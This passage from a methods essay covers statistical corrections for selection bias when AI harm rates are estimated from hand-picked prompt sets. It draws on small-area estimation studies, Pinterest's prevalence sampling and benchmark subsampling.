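Small differences in selection can produce these biases. At a true rate of 5 per cent, the bias is 1 point if harm-eliciting prompts are about 20 per cent more likely than others to be in the set, and 2 points if they are about 43 per cent more likely. Differences of this size seem easy to produce when a different person writes the prompts for each category.

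These figures follow from a normal model in which the evaluator knows both σ and σ_b. Real selection is more likely to multiply the odds of harm than to add a fixed number of points, so the biases would be larger in categories with high rates. That would change the exact minimum, but adding items would still not remove the bias.

An evaluator who omits the biases from the model will not notice the limit. If the true rates and the biases each have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across categories, the measured rates have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the model treats all of this variation as real differences between categories. It therefore pools less and gives a CV of 20 per cent after about 416 items per category, when the actual error is 2 percentage points, or 40 per cent of the rate.

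The evaluator cannot estimate σ_b from the scored items, because the distribution of the measured rates depends on σ and σ_b only through the sum σ² + σ_b². A standard deviation of 2.8 points could mean that the categories really differ by that much and the selection is harmless, or that all the categories have the same true rate and the differences come entirely from how the prompts were chosen. Both explanations predict the same data at every sample size, but the measured rates are correct under the first, while the evaluator should ignore their differences under the second. The evaluator also cannot separate the shared bias B from μ, because the data determine only μ + B.

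Without outside information, the evaluator can at least test how much the conclusion depends on σ_b. This adds one step to Dutey-Magni's planning procedure. After drawing the true rates, the evaluator adds a random bias to each category's rate, then simulates the harmful responses and compares the estimates with the true rates. Running the simulation with σ_b at 0, 1 and 2 points would show which categories stay within the ceiling. Meng suggests basing such assumptions on similar datasets whose true answer is known.

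### Weighting and modelling

The usual corrections rely on covariates that explain why some prompts are in the set and others are not. Suppose 80 per cent of the fraud prompts in a traffic log are direct requests, with a harm rate of 2 per cent, and the other 20 per cent are jailbreaks, with a harm rate of 17 per cent. The overall harm rate in the log is 5 per cent, but a test set with equal numbers of the two types would give a rate of 9.5 per cent.

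**Weighting** counts each direct request 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each jailbreak 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times, which brings the rate back to 5 per cent. With more covariates, such as language and length, the evaluator can estimate the weights from a random reference sample of prompts from the log. A logistic regression predicts whether a prompt comes from the test set or the reference sample, and prompts over-represented in the test set get smaller weights. The evaluator does not have to score any responses to the reference prompts.

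In **outcome modeling with poststratification**, the evaluator divides the prompts into cells, for example by category, type of attack and language, and estimates a harm rate for each cell with partial pooling. The estimate for a category is the average of its cells' rates, weighted by the number of prompts each cell has in the target population. The method needs those population counts, and it assumes that within each cell, the prompts chosen for the test are as likely to elicit harm as the prompts that weren't chosen.

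**Doubly robust methods** combine weighting with an outcome model. They average the predicted outcomes over the reference sample, then add the weighted average of the prediction errors among the chosen prompts. The formula resembles prediction-powered inference, except that the evaluator has to estimate the weights. In large samples, the result is correct if either the weights or the outcome model is right.

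All three fail when selection depends on something the covariates do not capture. In the example, suppose the tester also kept harm-eliciting prompts at twice the rate of others within each type of attack. The harm rate would then be 3.9 per cent among the selected direct requests and 29.1 per cent among the selected jailbreaks. Weighting by type gives 8.9 per cent, still far from 5 per cent. An experienced tester probably chooses prompts by their wording and a sense of what will work, which is hard to record as a covariate.

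The vaccine surveys show how this can happen. The Facebook survey did not weight its responses by education or race, and it under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey that weighted by both still overestimated the vaccination rate by 14 points.

### A comparison of the corrections

Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, tested several of these corrections on census microdata for 1,475,631 Californians, divided into 281 areas. The outcome was whether a person had public health coverage, and 60.3 per cent did. In each of 100 runs, the researchers drew a random sample of about 7,300 people, or 26 per area, and a biased sample of about 74,000. The chance of entering the biased sample depended mainly on income relative to the poverty line. The estimators could use age, race and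 sex but not income, so they could account for only part of the selection.

They set the strength of the selection at three levels, to match the range of errors that Pew Research Center had found in online opt-in panels:

| Setting | Correlation ρ | Bias of the raw average | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | −0.014 | −3.0 points | about 255 |
| Typical | −0.029 | −6.1 points | about 64 |
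| Extreme | −0.089 | −19.0 points | about 7 |

The next table gives the typical error for an area, in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error. The last column shows how often the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in the typical setting.

| Method | Samples used | Favourable | Typical | Extreme | Coverage, typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
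| Direct estimate | Random | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 91% |
| Pooled model | Random | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 95% |
| Weighted, not pooled | Both | 4.0 | 5.9 | 17.5 | 61% |
| Weighted and pooled | Both | 3.3 | 5.4 | 16.8 | 44% |
| Outcome model with poststratification | Biased | 3.5 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 32% |
| Biased sample used as a prior | Both | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 80% |
| Weights that also use the outcome, pooled | Both | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 94% |

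In the typical setting, a biased sample ten times as large as the random one barely improved on a pooled model of the random sample alone. Pooling the weighted estimates reduced their error from 5.9 to 5.4 points, but it narrowed their intervals so much that coverage fell from 61 to 44 per cent. In the extreme setting, the coverage of the weighted and pooled estimates was 0.1 per cent.

The most accurate method used the outcome as one predictor of membership in the biased sample. In a harm evaluation, this means scoring the responses to the random prompts too. If 5 per cent of the random items and 9.5 per cent of the chosen ones are harmful, harm-eliciting prompts are overrepresented in the chosen set, and the regression reduces their weight by about half. The random sample thus supplies information about selection that the covariates lack. The simulation, though, applied the same selection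 rule in every area, which an evaluator could not count on if different people wrote the prompts for different categories.

The method that uses the biased sample as a prior compares regressions fitted to the two samples and gives the biased one less influence the more they disagree. It was safer in the extreme setting, where it gave the biased sample almost no influence and coverage was 95 per cent. Coverage was lowest in the typical setting, where the bias was large enough to matter but too small for the two samples to disagree clearly.

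Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues did not test a strictly doubly robust method, and their prevalence of 60 per cent is far above a typical harm rate. With rare harms, a random sample of 26 items per category would contain only one or two harmful responses, so it would provide less information about the selection than it did in their test.

### Poorly covered categories

A test set may represent some categories much better than others. Čiginas (2026), in *Diagnostics-guided variance-inflated Fay-Herriot estimation from non-probability samples*, uses this to decide how far to trust each group's data. The method first weights the sample, then ranks the groups by three diagnostics:

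- the share of the group's population that is in the sample
- how much the weights vary within the group
- how closely the weighted sample matches the population on known covariates.

A group with poor diagnostics is more likely to receive extra variance in the Fay–Herriot model, which then gives less weight to the group's own data and more to the regression. This extra variance is something like σ_b² in the earlier formula. The method estimates it from how far the direct estimates for the groups that seem least reliable lie from the regression line.

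Čiginas tested the method on 2,839 Lithuanian service businesses in 23 economic activities, each with a known total monthly turnover. The aim was to estimate these totals from the 2,232 businesses in value-added-tax records, which under-represent small firms. The table shows the average error relative to the true total for three versions of the weights.

| Totals that the weights had to match | Weighting only | Standard Fay–Herriot | Inflated variances |
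|---|---|---|---|
| Number of businesses | 61.2% | 57.7% | 13.4% |
| Number and previous year's turnover | 38.2% | 38.4% | 34.1% |
| Number, turnover and employment | 38.4% | 38.5% | 35.8% |

With the simplest weights, the method cut the error by more than three quarters, while the standard pooled model hardly changed it. The first diagnostic also tracked the error of the weighted estimates closely, with a correlation of −0.90. But the gain was much smaller with the other two sets of weights, and adding information to the weights made the final estimates worse. An evaluator without the true totals could not have known which version to choose.

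The result is encouraging, but it comes from one population with unusually good data. The sample covered 79 per cent of the businesses, and tax and employment registers described every business. The coverage of a handwritten prompt set is unknown, because nobody knows how many fraud prompts exist. The method improves a group's estimate only if the regression predicts that group well. If a new kind of harm had few prompts and a high rate, the model would pull its estimate towards the rates of older, better-covered harms. Čiginas states that the method cannot identify unmeasured selection bias without outside information.

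### A random sample as a reference

A small random sample from the target population provides that information. Suppose the evaluator has removed the shared bias and knows the standard deviation σ_b of the remaining biases. Then even an unlimited number of chosen prompts provides at most as much information as p(1−p)/σ_b² random items per category, by the same reasoning as for pooled categories. In the twelve-category example with σ_b at 2 points, this limit is 119 items. Other categories supply another 119 through pooling, so each category still needs about 238 random items of its own to meet the ceiling, instead of 356. If σ_b is only 1 point, the chosen prompts provide as much information as up to 475 random items and could meet the ceiling by themselves.

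Estimating σ_b takes a large reference sample. With 100 random items in each of twelve categories, sampling alone gives each category's estimate a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Comparing these estimates with those from the chosen prompts would detect a σ_b of 2 points less than half the time. The shared bias is easier to measure, because all 1,200 random items contribute to one overall rate with a CV of about 13 per cent.

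Random sampling does not require giving every prompt the same chance. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has for more than a year drawn daily probability samples to measure how much of what its users see breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. The quantity of interest is the share of views that went to violating content on a given day. The system works in four steps:

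1. Give each item of content a weight, equal in the production setting to its number of views times a risk score from an existing safety model. A small constant added to the score ensures that no item has a zero chance.
2. Draw a sample with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Have a language model label the sampled items, and send a random part of them to human reviewers.
4. Calculate the violating share, counting each item's views in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

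The sample deliberately over-represents violations, but step 4 corrects for this because each item's chance of selection is known. For three policies, using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. If the score becomes less accurate, the estimates lose precision but stay unbiased. In a simulation with severely degraded scores, the intervals became 63 per cent wider, while the bias stayed below 0.3 per cent of the true value. Relying too heavily on the score also widens the intervals. Raising it to the fourth power made them 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because a few items with tiny chances of selection then had very large weights.

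Dobi and colleagues also use one daily sample for every breakdown, such as by country or by age of the content. They estimate each segment separately, so partial pooling could be added for small segments. The estimates are precise because the samples are large, with the three policies using between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, enough to detect changes of 5 to 6.5 per cent in the weekly average. The absolute rates are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with harm rates for AI systems.

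An evaluator with a traffic log can use the same idea on a smaller scale. The earlier judge catches 80 per cent of harmful responses and flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, so in a category with a harm rate of 5 per cent it flags 8.75 per cent of all responses. About 46 per cent of the flagged responses are harmful, compared with 1.1 per cent of the rest. If human reviewers check 60 random responses from the flagged group and 132 from the other, about 15 per cent of the sample will be harmful. Weighting each group's harm rate by its share of all responses gives 0.0875 × 45.7 + 0.9125 × 1.1, or 5 per cent.

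A CV of 20 per cent takes these 192 reviews, compared with 316 if the evaluator uses the same judge to correct a simple random sample and 475 without the judge. The calculation is optimistic, because the reviewed unflagged responses would include only one or two harmful ones. In almost a quarter of tests they would include none, and the estimate would then leave out the fifth of harmful responses that the judge fails to flag. A cautious evaluator would review more unflagged responses than the formula gives.

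Evaluators sometimes have no log of real requests to draw from, for example before a system is released. They can still collect a large pool of prompts from many writers and draw the test set from it at random, as MLCommons did for AILuminate. They can then generalize from the test set to the pool, but how well the pool represents real requests is a separate question.

### When the prompt set is the target

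An evaluator can treat the prompt set itself as the target population, as Kawano, Li and Parker do for benchmarks. There is then no selection bias, because no prompt outside the set matters. If the evaluator scores a random sample of the set, the direct estimates are unbiased for that set and partial pooling works as in Kawano, Li and Parker's experiments, regardless of who wrote the prompts or why.

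The samples can also be smaller because the set of prompts is finite, which is also why direct estimates of phi-4's accuracy improved faster than the simple formula assumes. If an unlimited population would require n₀ prompts, a set of N prompts requires a sample of about n₀/(1 + n₀/N). At a harm rate of 5 per cent, a category of 1,000 prompts needs a sample of 322 instead of 475. A category of 100 needs 83, so the evaluator may as well run all 100. Sampling is therefore most useful for large sets, or where human review is expensive.

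*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) has 255,854 questions about Taiwan, too many to be practical to run for every model, so its leaderboard uses about 22,000, with up to 150 per subject. A hash of each question's content determines which ones are used, so the selection doesn't depend on whether models answer them correctly. As a check, one model answered the full set and scored 82.2 per cent. Weighting the subjects as they are in the smaller sample would lower this to about 80.1 per cent, because the large medical subjects, on which the model did well, make up a smaller share of that sample. Even a valid subsample therefore needs each subject weighted by its size in the full set, which corrects the difference.

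Choosing the subsample at random matters here too. Some evaluators instead use earlier models' results to pick the questions that best predict a model's full score. Kawano, Li and Parker cite Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, who found that none of these methods consistently predicted the full score better than the average of a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones.

A valid estimate for a fixed set of prompts extends to other prompts only if the set was sampled from the same distribution as those prompts (*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) audited ten benchmarks and found that seven had excluded between 20 and 99.97 per cent of the units they evaluated. For five, the documentation did not fully describe the restrictions. On one benchmark, widening the set of candidate answers reversed the ranking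 of two models.

Li adds that filtering benchmark items by the outputs of certain models can also affect the results of models that weren't used in the filtering. Harm sets are often vulnerable to this. If testers keep the prompts on which an older system failed, that system's harm rate on the set will be high by construction. A newer system may then look safer partly because it fails on different prompts, which the set does not contain. Each system's rate is still correct for the fixed set, but a developer who publishes it under the heading "fraud" should say that it describes, for example, 1,000 prompts collected from an earlier model's failures.
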